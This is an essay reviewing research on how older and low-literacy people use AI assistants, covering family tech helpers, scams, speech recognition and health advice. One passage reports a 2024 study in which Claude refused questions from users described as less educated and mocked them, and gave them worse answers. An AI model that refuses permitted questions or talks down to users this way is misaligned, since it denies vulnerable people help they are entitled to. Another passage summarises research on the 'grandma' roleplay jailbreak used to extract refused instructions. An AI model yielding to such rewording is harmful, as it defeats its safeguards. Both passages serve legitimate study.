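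The team then spent 20 weeks testing spoken medication reminders with seven of the pairs. About 38 percent of the exchanges came from misunderstandings. People asked the speaker whether it was sure they had not already taken the pill, and it could not explain why it had reminded them. Without an explanation, someone with a poor memory has to risk either missing a dose or taking it twice.

With a language model, users don't need exact commands. Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing an assistant called Robin, which runs on Echo Dots in the apartments of older people who live independently within an assisted living community. Robin starts a conversation twice a day, at times the resident picks. Some conversations last more than five minutes and dozens of turns. Expectations have risen too. A retired English teacher, for example, thought Robin discussed her book like a student who had read only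 the study notes.

The study has not run long enough to show whether residents will keep using Robin, and its logs alone will not be enough to tell. This is because the logs look the same whether a resident heard a reminder and acted on it without saying anything, or missed it because they were out at lunch.

Other recent studies are larger or broader, but shorter. Viranda (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, had 80 older people talk at home with a language-model assistant that led them through activities such as recalling their past. They completed 473 sessions in three days, nearly six each, and sessions averaged 19 turns and six minutes. So older volunteers can hold a spoken conversation with such a system, but three days is only about long enough to see appropriation.

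For AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), 19 people over 50 kept diaries about AI for three days, and researchers interviewed 12 of them. AARP found the over-80s the most hesitant, but they still used AI selectively. Charles does not want a computer controlling his home and would not trust AI with his health or his wife's. But he had AI write questions for a heat pump installer and then compare the bids, so he is hard to classify as either a user or a refuser. Denny, in the same age group, uses Google's Gemini to check things that seem suspicious. A man in the youngest group, aged 50 to 64, worried that AI "might help me too much" and leave him dependent on it. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is.

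None of these newer studies has yet reported on older people living with a language-model assistant for as long as Nimrod and Edan's participants lived with a speaker. The older findings about phrasing are probably out of date. The findings about habits and the need for help depend less on the software, and there is no obvious reason they would have changed.

### Learning in company and learning late

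The first users of generative AI learned it differently. Heuser and Vulpius (2026), in *'Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again'*, studied two Reddit forums, one for ChatGPT and one for the image generator Midjourney, when both tools were new to the public. People there learned together, mostly by playing with no particular purpose. The paper describes three kinds of play, which are jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules), roleplaying, and asking "what if". The title refers to a jailbreak in which a user asks the chatbot to play a grandmother who tells stories about making napalm, to get instructions it would otherwise refuse to give.

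The game is silly but instructive, and nothing is at stake. Players learn that rewording a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer, and they see hundreds of other people's failures as well as their own. Someone who has seen a chatbot confidently produce nonsense in a game has some reason to be wary when it sounds just as confident about a pension. Heuser and Vulpius did not test whether the players became better judges of AI, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

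A person who starts years later, alone, with a question about a bill, gets none of that practice, so the first mistake may be a serious one. Friends of the same age may not be able to help either. In Seo and Ammari's *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), one woman said that people at her day-care centre often talked about their smartphone troubles but rarely fixed them, because they were all of a similar age.

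But older people do learn together in other ways. Seo and Ammari interviewed 22 older Korean immigrants in and around New York, 20 of them women, through a Buddhist temple and a day-care centre. Many distrusted YouTube's recommendations, so they searched for channels they knew and passed links to one another on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, they talked over the news in person and turned to channels that relatives and friends had already vetted. At first some repeated a false rumour of a second declaration. Relatives and friends objected, a check that someone learning alone would not have, and people became stricter about which sources they used.

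People who adopt a technology late get a more settled product and are more likely to have somebody nearby who knows how it works. This advantage is smaller for AI than for a washing machine. In *Technology Caregiving*, Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira (2026) reviewed 36 articles on how older people get help with digital tasks and found that updates repeatedly made what people had learned obsolete, so that they became beginners again. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the screen, so even an experienced user may not notice that anything needs relearning.

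### Who sets it up and who holds the password

In the 36 articles that Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira reviewed, the usual helper is a relative, friend or neighbour who gives unplanned help, during ordinary contact, with a device or app the older person already has. Helpers taught the older person in 25 of the articles and did the task for them in 27. Most of the articles cover messaging, shopping, banking or video calls, and none of those on a single activity is about using a chatbot. However, the steps are much the same for a chatbot with an account.

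**Setting up the account.** An app may require an email address, a password and a code sent to the phone before it can be used. One of Seo and Ammari's participants often gives up halfway when an app asks for a login, and several struggled because error messages and privacy prompts appeared in English even when the app itself was in Korean. So a relative, such as a daughter or grandson, sets up the account. That relative generally also chooses the settings, including what the company may do with the conversations, and the older person may never see the settings screen.

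Many older people write their passwords down or leave them with a helper. Some services don't let a helper act openly on someone's behalf, so the helper logs in as the older person. A carer in one of the reviewed studies called this system "open to abuse" but also a quick and face-saving way to keep someone going. Sharing a password also gives up much of the older person's privacy. In another study, a relative imagined a man who had lost money gambling and could not ask his daughter to send a payment, because she would see why he needed it. A chatbot account exposes more than payments, since it usually keeps past conversations about health, family or debts. Some helpers avoid password problems by installing a fingerprint reader or a password manager. Others remove the phone's passcode altogether, which also makes the phone easier for a thief to use.

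**Asking when something looks wrong.** A helper at a distance often cannot see the screen. One told a relative to look for three dots, but she kept pressing a similar icon. Older people also know that their helpers may be at work or in meetings, so some save up their questions and ask them all at once to avoid being a nuisance. This works well for a muddled photo album but badly for a message that demands money within the hour.

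**When the helper leaves.** When staff at one care home resigned, they took the Skype login details with them, and residents who had been making video calls no longer could. One man told Seo and Ammari that people who have no children or speak no English may leave a device broken for months until someone they know comes to fix it. Losing a helper could matter more for people with mild cognitive impairment. Zubatiy and colleagues found that care partners tended to take over setting reminders instead of continuing to teach the commands. The researchers counted a care partner's use as a success for the person being helped, even if that person never talked to the smart speaker. This is reasonable as proxy use, but the person's access then depends on the care partner, who is often an older person too.

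A language model could take over part of the helper's job. *Helping the Helper* (2026) tested this idea with 34 older people, with a median age of 72, who rated follow-up questions and solutions that a model had written for technology problems. In about 82 percent of the ratings they said they could follow the solution, and in another 13 percent they said maybe. However, rating instructions is easier than carrying them out on a phone that has just locked, and the volunteers were well educated. Ten of the 27 who gave their education had a master's degree or a doctorate.

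### What it costs to ask

Seo and Ammari's interviews suggest that older people who don't ask their families for help may still need it, though families often assume they don't. One woman's son told her, "If you can't do it, don't use it", and she wondered whether he would look down on her in the same way when she grew older and truly needed him. Another woman stopped asking her son because of the look he gave her. She now goes to a phone shop and tips the staff $20 or $30 for help without nagging, but this means handing her phone to a near stranger.

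The same complaint comes up among older people who already use AI. *Who adapts to whom* (2026) reports on interviews with 36 people over 60 who had used or tried it. One wanted to learn, but the child who tried to teach them never had the patience to explain things clearly. Helpers have understandable reasons for losing patience. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira quote one who has two jobs, two children and a father to look after. Eleven of the articles they reviewed describe helping as a burden, and three describe it as rewarding. When helpers ran out of time or patience, they often stopped teaching and did the task themselves, whether or not the older person wanted to learn.

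Some of the Korean immigrants responded by avoiding digital services. One woman goes to the bank in person because she knows she could not sort out a problem with online banking in English. Another participant once spent three days getting a locked account reopened. Seo and Ammari regard such choices as refusal, a deliberate way of protecting dignity, rather than a lack of skill. The woman who goes to the bank in person has surely thought about it. But another participant said she would like to try Apple Pay and did not have the courage, which sounds more like exclusion. A bank could fairly test the two explanations by offering telephone help in Korean, which might lead some of the people who now avoid online banking to use it.

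Some older people in the reviewed studies were glad of a technical problem because it brought their children round. One who tried a tool that saved their earlier questions found it useful but missed their daughter's detailed explanations. A chatbot that answered every question would remove the burden of helping, but also these occasions for family contact.

*Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent-Grandchild Relationships* (2026) describes a ten-day experiment with 104 pairs of grandparents and grandchildren, in which a chatbot talked to each of them and passed everyday news between them. Grandparents were more willing to talk to the chatbot when it had news of the grandchild. Both generations reported less anxiety, though ten days is short. Such a chatbot also needs clear limits on what it may pass on.

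### When a caller sounds like a grandson

Relatives matter most for safety when something looks wrong. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) asked older people what they would do about deepfake impersonation, in which a fraudster uses AI to copy a relative's voice or face and pleads for money. They ran six focus groups in early 2025 with 37 people aged 70 to 94 (the study's stated minimum age was 65), all living in one independent living facility in the north-eastern United States.

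Most had heard of such calls. Some could not imagine falling for one, while people who had lost money to fraud before tended to be more afraid. Their defences all involved younger relatives, and each had a weakness.

| Defence | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unknown callers | A real caller will leave a message | People missed urgent news, such as medical notifications |
| Ring the family back | A relative confirms or denies the story | Nobody may pick up in time |
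| Use a code word or family question | A stranger does not know the answer | The person must first suspect the call |

One woman had already used the last of these when a caller addressed her as grandma. She asked which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up. A fraudster who had looked up the family online could have given a name, so an agreed code word is safer than a question about facts.

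Ringing back on a number the person already has seems the soundest of the three defences, provided it is a fixed rule for any request for money, because then nobody has to judge whether a voice is genuine. But LaRubbio and colleagues recorded only what people said they did or would do, and did not play anyone a copied voice. The participants also had relatives to ring, and someone without any could not use two of the three defences.

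Younger relatives had advised many of the participants to avoid unknown callers, and one grandson reasoned that anybody with something important to say would leave a message. The advice was well meant, but it contributed to the missed medical notifications, which the relatives may not have foreseen. Helpers make mistakes, and the people who rely on them have little means of noticing. One helper in the review by Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira had to look up an unfamiliar platform before explaining it. If that helper had asked a chatbot and got a wrong answer, the older person would have heard it from a trusted relative, without any label identifying it as AI output. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and the review did not examine whether the help people got was effective.

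### When the helper takes the money

The access a helper needs to pay an older person's bills also lets a dishonest helper steal. The largest estimate of these losses comes from AARP, working with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They estimate that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation, and that people the victim knows take $20.3 billion of it, or 72 percent.

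Bank records seem to contradict this. *Elder Financial Exploitation*, from the US Treasury's financial crimes office (FinCEN), analyzes 155,415 reports that banks and other financial firms filed between June 2022 and June 2023. About 80 percent concerned scams by strangers, and the rest concerned theft by someone the victim trusted.

Much of the difference probably comes from victims who keep quiet. According to AARP (2023), 87.5 percent of people exploited by someone they know never report it to the authorities, compared with about a third of those exploited by strangers. AARP and NORC corrected their figures for this. If the correction were a simple multiplication, it would work as follows:

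- known offenders: one dollar in 8 is reported, because 1 / (1 − 0.875) = 8, so $20.3 billion in losses means about $2.5 billion reported
- strangers: two dollars in 3 are reported, because 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5, so $8 billion in losses means about $5.3 billion reported

On these assumptions, strangers account for about two-thirds of the losses reported to the authorities, but people the victim knows account for most of the losses that occur. The actual method also combines three data sets and removes duplicates, but this simpler calculation shows how heavily the 72 percent figure depends on the estimated share of victims who don't report. If only 75 percent of victims who knew the offender didn't report, losses to known offenders would fall by half, to about $10 billion, which is still more than the losses to strangers. Earlier estimates of the total ranged from $2.9 billion to $273.5 billion,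 so none of these figures should be read as precise.

FinCEN warns that more reports of scams do not mean that scams are more common, and says that theft by trusted people probably goes underreported. Adult children were the offenders in nearly 40 percent of the theft cases its analysts read. NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, a summary for American credit unions, puts the median amount at $23,762 in reports of theft and $33,499 in reports of scams. Thieves mostly used cash withdrawals, cards, transfers and online bill payment. A helper may well have set up the online bill payment.

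In a July 2023 AARP survey of 1,169 American adults, 21 percent knew somebody aged 50 or over whom an acquaintance or relative had exploited financially. Several respondents may have had the same victim in mind, so this figure doesn't measure the share of older people who have been exploited.

None of these sources records how many of the thieves had been helping with technology. People the victim knows include neighbours, paid carers and relatives who never touched the victim's phone. Nobody knows how many people help with technology honestly either, so the risk of asking a son to install an app can't be calculated. The figures do justify separating technical help from control of money where a family can. One person can set up the phone without being able to move money, and a second relative can check the statements.

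A chatbot could in principle offer a second opinion without involving the helper, as Gemini does for Denny. Someone uneasy about a nephew's use of her bank card might find it easier to ask a chatbot than his mother. But if the nephew set up the account and still knows the password, he can read what she asked.

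## How people with low literacy reach AI and what it gives them

People who read poorly often need someone's help with everyday reading as well as with technology. A man who cannot understand a letter from the pension office has to show it to a relative, a neighbour or a clerk, who then learns about his personal affairs. An AI voice assistant could let him ask about the letter in private, provided it recognises his speech correctly and he has some way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

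### How many adults read poorly

The number of people with low literacy depends on how literacy is defined. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counts people as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Our World in Data (2026) points out that this does not show whether they can fill in a job application or follow health instructions. Even by this low standard, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. Two-thirds of them were women, and most lived in sub-Saharan Africa or in central and southern Asia.

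The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a harder test. Its Survey of Adult Skills asks people aged 16 to 65 questions about texts they have read and scores them from below Level 1 to Level 5. People at or below Level 1 typically struggle to find one plainly stated fact in a short text or to fill in a basic form, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*. Meierkord (2025), in *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives*, puts one in four adults across the OECD in that group. The OECD's headline figure is 31 percent, but that includes people who read adequately and are weak only at arithmetic.

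Schooling is a poor substitute for either test. Some governments infer literacy from years of schooling. Our World in Data's *How is literacy measured?* gives the examples of Greece, which requires six years of primary school, and Paraguay, which requires two, so someone who left school after four years would count as literate only in Paraguay. Schooling also doesn't show whether someone can read the language of the test. In the OECD survey, 31 percent of the people who could not take the test because they did not know the language well enough had a qualification beyond secondary school. An engineer who has just moved to Denmark may be unable to read a Danish benefit letter, but she can photograph it and read a chatbot's translation, whereas someone who cannot read any language needs the answer spoken.

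### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI farming assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. It traces how such a system handles a call from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who asks in Swahili when she should plant.

1. Speech recognition turns her voice into Swahili text.
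2. Translation software turns the text into English.
3. The system works out that the question is about beans and depends on the weather, and fetches a forecast.
4. A language model finds the relevant advice in a library of farming documents and writes an answer.
5. Translation software puts the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

The user hears the answer five to eight seconds after asking. It will sound just as fluent even if the software mistook beans for another crop at the first step.

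A user's phone determines which services she can reach. With a basic phone she can call a phone line, where answers have to be short. With a smartphone she can also send voice notes on WhatsApp and get pictures or video back. Most of the five teams offered both a phone line and an app or messaging service. If her family shares one phone, other members may be able to play her voice notes.

Developers cannot always use the channel that suits people best. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes how the makers of VetBot, an assistant for livestock farmers, settled for a web app because setting up a WhatsApp business account took so long. It also discusses FarmerChat, a farming assistant used in Kenya. Language models could write Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, but no speech recognition existed for it, so farmers who could speak Kikuyu but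 not read or type it had no way to use AI in their own language.

### How often the software mishears

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words that the software substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I), and divide by the number of words the person actually said (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Because software can insert words that nobody said, the rate can exceed 100 percent.

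*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on unscripted speech in African languages. The table gives results for Sahara-v2, which was the most accurate on average, and for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 7% | 17% |
| Swahili | 7% | 8% |
| Amharic | 25% | 25% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 30% |
| Luganda | 39% | 31% |
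| Fulani | 35% | 73% |

Awobade and colleagues work for the company that makes Sahara-v2. They looked for faulty recordings among those their best model got most wrong and, after listening, removed about a tenth of the samples, which may have inflated that model's results. The Fulani figures come from only 46 sentences.

Freely available models do somewhat worse. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 of them on 39 African languages, and the best typically got about a third of the words wrong. Only about a tenth of the letters were wrong, so many of the wrong words were nearly right.

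A high error rate does not mean that a language is inherently hard for speech recognition software. In *WaxalNet* (2026), models adapted to a single language got 11 percent of words wrong in Luganda, far fewer than either system in the table, though on a different set of recordings. Models adapted in the same way got 69 percent of words wrong in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana.

Word error rates can also make software look worse than it is. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) tested five commercial systems on Hindi recordings and got rates between 83 and 101 percent. When they used a language model to exclude differences that left the meaning or the sound much the same, such as alternative spellings, the rates fell to between 6 and 13 percent. The African figures were not adjusted this way, so some of those errors are probably harmless too.

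A wrong digit can harm someone asking about a payment. Sahara-v2 got 20 percent of the words wrong in sentences containing a number, but that figure covers every word, so it doesn't show how often the number itself was wrong.

Dalmia and colleagues come closer to measuring the damage. They built a phone agent that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme, and are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, an Indian charity. A language model picks the answers out of what the mother says, and fixed rules check them and choose the next question. The published test used recordings by five women, who sometimes spoke in noisy places, far from the microphone, or unusually fast or slowly.

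The eleven language models the researchers tried filled in 93 to 100 percent of fields correctly from perfect transcripts. With transcripts from speech recognition, the typical score fell by 7 to 14 points, depending on the recogniser. The combination of recogniser and language model they chose got 92.5 percent of fields right. If errors in different fields were independent, a ten-field form would be entirely correct about 46 percent of the time (0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.46). If the errors were concentrated in a few calls, more forms would be entirely correct.

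Some mistakes do more harm than others. If the agent cannot get a valid clinic name after a few tries, it moves on, but if it cannot get a valid district, it ends the call, so a woman whose accent the software cannot understand goes unenrolled. The rules reject a nine-digit phone number but accept a ten-digit number with one wrong digit, and the programme may then never reach her. Dalmia and colleagues report no results from live callers, who hesitate and correct themselves more than people reading a script.

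### What services in use have achieved

The largest user survey covered the farming assistants, and users liked them. The research firm 60 Decibels asked more than 800 farmers how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend the service. The overall score, which is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less, was about 60, compared with 46 for digital farming services worldwide. Women gave higher scores than men.

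In the same survey, however, a third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so. The problem is probably more common among farmers in general, because the sample was unusually well educated, with 30 percent holding a university, polytechnic or other higher degree. Half of those who had not acted on the advice said they could not get or afford the supplies. The evidence so far shows that farmers were satisfied, but it does not yet show whether they benefited, and Collis and colleagues say that studies of harvests and incomes are still to come.

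Farmers often told their neighbours what they had heard. The advice therefore reaches people who would never ring the service, but what fits one farmer's crop and soil may not suit a neighbour's.

Maurya (2026) compared voice directly with other formats in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*. In late 2025, 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar were each asked the same ten questions in one of six ways, and could decline to answer.

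| How the questions reached her | Average share answered |
|---|---|
| A volunteer read out a printed form | 46% |
| A web form, with optional audio | 51% |
| A voice on a web page, with answers to tap | 68% |
| An automated voice on the phone | 74% |
| An AI phone agent that reminded her she could skip questions | 83% |
| The same agent with local dialect and murmurs of attention | 89% |

Privacy may explain much of the gain from voice. The questions covered periods, contraception and who decides whether to have another child, and many women may have preferred telling a machine to telling a local volunteer. Poor reading cannot explain the whole pattern, because the women who did worst had the form read to them.

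The comparison was not randomised either. Each volunteer handled a single format, and each format had only three or four volunteers, so one brusque volunteer could have lowered the results for a whole format. Maurya selected women without an undergraduate degree and did not test their reading, though 38 percent had never been to school. Still, differences between volunteers are unlikely to explain all of the 43-point gap between the first row of the table and the last. The gap suggests that women with little schooling will stay on the line with a voice agent, but it does not show whether the agent gives them good information.

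### Whether models answer some people worse

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether language models give worse answers to people who seem less educated. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models answered fewer questions correctly when the user was described as less educated or as a non-native English speaker. The drop was largest for users described as both. On school science questions, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

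Claude also refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with less than 4 percent when it had no description of the user. About 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. One refusal described the question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although Claude answered the same question correctly for other users.

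Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their invented user descriptions were caricatures, and few people tell a chatbot how much schooling they have had. Later studies using similar methods had similar results. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), nine of the 14 user descriptions that produced the worst results included "less than high school-educated", and four included "elderly". *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that what users disclose about themselves can change whether a factual answer is correct.

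The evidence on newer models is milder. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) worded each of 60 low-risk medical questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine, in many ways in English and Chinese. Some versions used medical terms and clear structure, and others used the looser wording of someone who knows little about health. The researchers tested these versions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, which newer ones have since replaced. The models hardly ever refused to answer, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

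But all five models left more out when the wording suggested low health literacy. The answers tended to omit explanations, warning signs or next steps. The effect was small, at about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, while the best and worst models differed by about 0.79 points. Someone who reads poorly would therefore gain much more from a better model than from better phrasing. Xu and colleagues also told the models to keep the medical content the same however the person wrote. Four models then gave more complete answers, while the fifth, DeepSeek, gave slightly less complete ones.

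Models may have moved from refusing and misinforming less educated people to giving them slightly thinner answers, but the two experiments differ too much to prove it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues told the models outright that the user had little education, while Xu and colleagues left the models to infer it from the wording. Nobody seems to have rerun the 2024 test on the latest models.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, looked at fluency instead of education. They translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at controlled levels of skill, and gave a sample of them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They scored the English on several qualities, each on a four-point scale, and one extra point on any of them raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21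 points higher. How well the request developed its ideas and how correct its spelling and punctuation were mattered most. The effect of poorly developed ideas is not really a bias, since a vague request gives any adviser less to work with.

None of these experiments used speech. Speaking avoids spelling mistakes, but the speech recogniser may mishear the user and pass a garbled question to the model. The user may also speak a language that the model handles less well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports higher error rates in languages such as Swahili and Burmese, and poorer answers to questions in Amharic about everyday Ethiopian life. Models' knowledge of local benefits rules is likely to be limited too.

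### Checking an answer without reading

Most of the checks that chatbots offer are written, such as links to web pages and the small-print reminder that AI makes mistakes. A caller gets neither, and when she hangs up she has nothing to reread or show to her daughter. If she forgets which document to bring, she has to ring again and may get a different answer. Voice notes are better because they stay in the chat and she can play them to somebody she trusts. A phone service could provide some of this benefit by offering to repeat the answer slowly.

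Asking a voice assistant for its source is only limited help to someone with low literacy, because the assistant can wrongly name the district office as the source of a rule and the user cannot look it up.

Consent is also difficult for users who can't read a privacy policy. Reading a 3,000-word policy aloud at 150 words a minute takes twenty minutes, so in practice they agree to something they have not heard. In Maurya's study, the women gave consent by speaking in the language they preferred, which is a workable alternative for short exchanges. The more careful versions of the agent also reminded them during the call that they could skip a question or stop. A company that wants to keep recordings for years could also ask for consent aloud, though it would find this harder to explain in a sentence.

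Someone who reads the answer aloud to the user can fill some of these gaps and may spot a mistake. In India, community health workers already do much of this work, enrolling people individually through conversation. But that person also learns what the user asked, so a user who wants privacy has to go without someone to check the answer.

### One question, three answers

Suppose Meena, a widow in Bihar who cannot read, has not received her pension for two months. She does not know that her yearly proof that she is alive is overdue. She phones an AI assistant and asks where her money is.

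| | What she hears | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Take your identity card to the local office and renew your proof of life, which is free | The payments resume |
| Wrong answer | Widows with an adult son no longer qualify | She stops asking and loses money she is owed |
| Fraudulent answer | The money is ready, but first pay a small fee and read out the code we have just sent you | The offender empties her account |

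All three can come in the same warm, fluent Hindi. The wrong answer might come from a misheard word, an outdated document or a rule from another state. Someone who can read could search for the rule and find that it does not exist. Meena has no reason to suspect the answer, and no one has taken anything from her that she could report.

To give Meena the fraudulent answer, an offender needs to get her on the phone, either by calling her or by spreading a false number for the pension office. The code arrives in a text message that often includes a written warning not to share it, but Meena may be able to read out the digits even if she can't read the warning.

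Meena would miss out on parts of a real service if she strictly followed the usual advice never to give personal details over the phone, because the genuine agent that Dalmia and colleagues built asks callers for their phone number and the last four digits of their national identity number. She would do better with the same defence as against a fake grandson, which here means checking with the local office before she pays anything, reads out a code or gives up a claim. This guards against wrong answers as well as fraudulent ones, but it requires a journey or a call, which the assistant was meant to spare her.

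### What is known about fraud against this group

There is almost no direct evidence on whether people who read poorly lose more to AI-enabled fraud. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) may seem the closest study, but its 31 respondents were all professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, not poor readers. Nearly all were Nigerian, and most lived in Britain or the United States. Oluwasanya recruited them in January 2026 by sending a questionnaire to friends and colleagues on LinkedIn and WhatsApp and asking them to pass it on.

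Nearly a quarter said they had been targeted by a scam in the past year. Oluwasanya describes these scams as AI-enabled, but the question covered any scam that mentioned a relative, friend or contact in the home country, so an ordinary text message claiming that a cousin was in hospital would have counted.

The main finding is that having been a target before was the strongest predictor of vulnerability. However, the vulnerability score already contains that answer. Oluwasanya built it from four things, which were worry about scams (W), having been a recent target (T), confidence in spotting AI content (C) and effort spent checking suspicious messages (E). In simplified form,

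vulnerability = W + T − C − E.

The analysis then used T, C and E, three of the score's four parts, along with a few other answers, to predict the score. Even if the four parts were unrelated and varied equally, those three would account for three-quarters of the variation in the score, so the reported figure of 88 percent is much less impressive than it looks. The apparent protection from confidence and from checking has the same flaw.

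Even with a sounder measure of vulnerability, a survey taken at one moment could not separate three possible explanations. Offenders may return to people who seemed promising the first time, as Oluwasanya suggests. Being a target may also make people worry more, or some people may be better at noticing attempts. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had lost money. It found that sending money home made no difference, but a sample this small could easily miss a real effect.

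To learn whether low literacy exposes people to fraud, researchers would have to test participants' reading, follow them for a year or more, and count both fraud attempts and losses. They would also have to ask their questions aloud, because a written questionnaire shared on LinkedIn reaches almost nobody who reads poorly.

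## Trust and manipulation in conversations with AI

A conversation with a genuine AI product can leave someone worse off even when no fraudster is involved. This can happen in four distinct ways, and people often call all of them manipulation.

| | What the user does | What the system does | Where harm enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Acts on an answer without checking it | Gives a wrong or incomplete answer in fluent language | The answer is wrong and nobody catches it |
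| Emotional attachment | Returns for company and comes to care about the system | Responds warmly at any hour, and may profess feelings | The attachment crowds out other people, or the user takes a risk for its sake |
| Persuasion | Follows a case for a view, a cause or a purchase | Argues one side | The claims are false, or the user does not know that the system has a side |
| Exploitation by design | Uses the product as the company intended | Pursues the company's goal in ways that work best on lonely, confused or trusting people | The company gains from the user's weakness |

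A more accurate model would help a man who asks about his medication but do little for one who has fallen in love with a chatbot persona.

### Why people who know little about AI may welcome it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports, from seven studies, that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. Most of the studies measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores would let a chatbot do more of the work on their written assignments. Among 401 online workers, those with lower scores had used five kinds of AI tool more often in the previous six months.

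Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, which they attribute to a sense of magic. Someone who does not know how software could predict whether a joke is funny is more likely to feel awe when it does so, and that awe makes the software attractive. The pattern reversed for tasks that seem to need no human qualities, such as calculation, where people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. People who knew less also thought AI less capable and feared it more, so they were not more trusting in every way.

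This can be true even though older and less educated people use AI less in the surveys, because AI literacy is different from age or schooling. Among the 401 workers, it had no clear relationship with age or income. Being willing to use AI is also different from having the opportunity. Tully and colleagues described the chatbot to the students, showed them a sample of its writing and told them to assume it was free. Many older people have had no such introduction, and some have never heard of chatbots.

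The link between AI literacy and actual use is also modest. Among the online workers, a score one standard deviation higher on AI literacy, or about two more correct answers out of 17, was associated with about 0.2 points less use on a five-point scale. Literacy alone explained about 7 percent of the variation in use.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the same workers' answers and found that the link between AI literacy and use depends on the tool. For image generators, productivity tools, website design and health apps, each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with 32 percent lower odds of ever having used the tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6 percent lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. When he used the original paper's control variables, the link for writing assistants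 became stronger but was statistically reliable only for frequency of use. Because the reanalysis covers only one study's data, it neither confirms nor refutes the other six studies.

In the study of online workers, people who were readier to adopt technology in general had used AI slightly more. Stone went too far in a press release about the research, *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, by writing that tech-savvy consumers are not leading the adoption of AI.

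Someone can therefore know little about AI, be open to it and still not use it, because they have no easy access to it. That openness would start to matter when an assistant appears in a familiar app or on a phone line. Older customers' readiness to try Ctrip's assistant fits this explanation, although travel records don't measure what anyone knew about AI.

### Health questions and wrong answers

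Over-reliance on AI could do the most damage in health. AARP surveyed 1,031 Americans aged 50 and over in February 2026. Among those who use AI, 41 percent had asked it a health question, and 62 percent expected to do so in the next year.

Only 11 percent of them had given an AI tool a document such as a test result or an insurance statement, and 4 percent had connected their medical records or a wellness app. This caution protects their privacy, but it can make the answers worse. For example, a chatbot cannot warn a woman that a new tablet reacts badly with an old one if she has not given it her list of medicines.

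The danger depends greatly on the question. Xu and colleagues' reviewers found no factual errors in answers to low-risk medical questions. But AARP cites an evaluation in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of the emergencies tested. For conditions such as respiratory failure and diabetic crisis, it suggested staying at home or booking an appointment. A person who wrongly stays at home with respiratory failure may have no chance to correct the mistake. The evaluation used simulated cases, and the figure does not apply to health questions in general.

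Older people who save up their questions to avoid bothering their children may be tempted to ask a chatbot about chest pain at night. As with calls that ask for money, following a fixed rule is safer than judging each answer. The rule here is to ring the emergency services about sudden or severe symptoms and use the chatbot later to explain the hospital's letter.

A pleasant manner can make an answer more convincing. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, showed 140 older people storyboards in which a voice assistant gave an older man a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. The storyboards varied the assistant's personality and whether it cited past conversations or live information from the home. Participants rated the explanations more favourably when the assistant sounded agreeable, whichever evidence it cited. They also paid attention to the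 evidence, and valued live information especially in emergencies. The experiment did not test the most important question for safety, whether an agreeable voice leads people to accept a wrong explanation.

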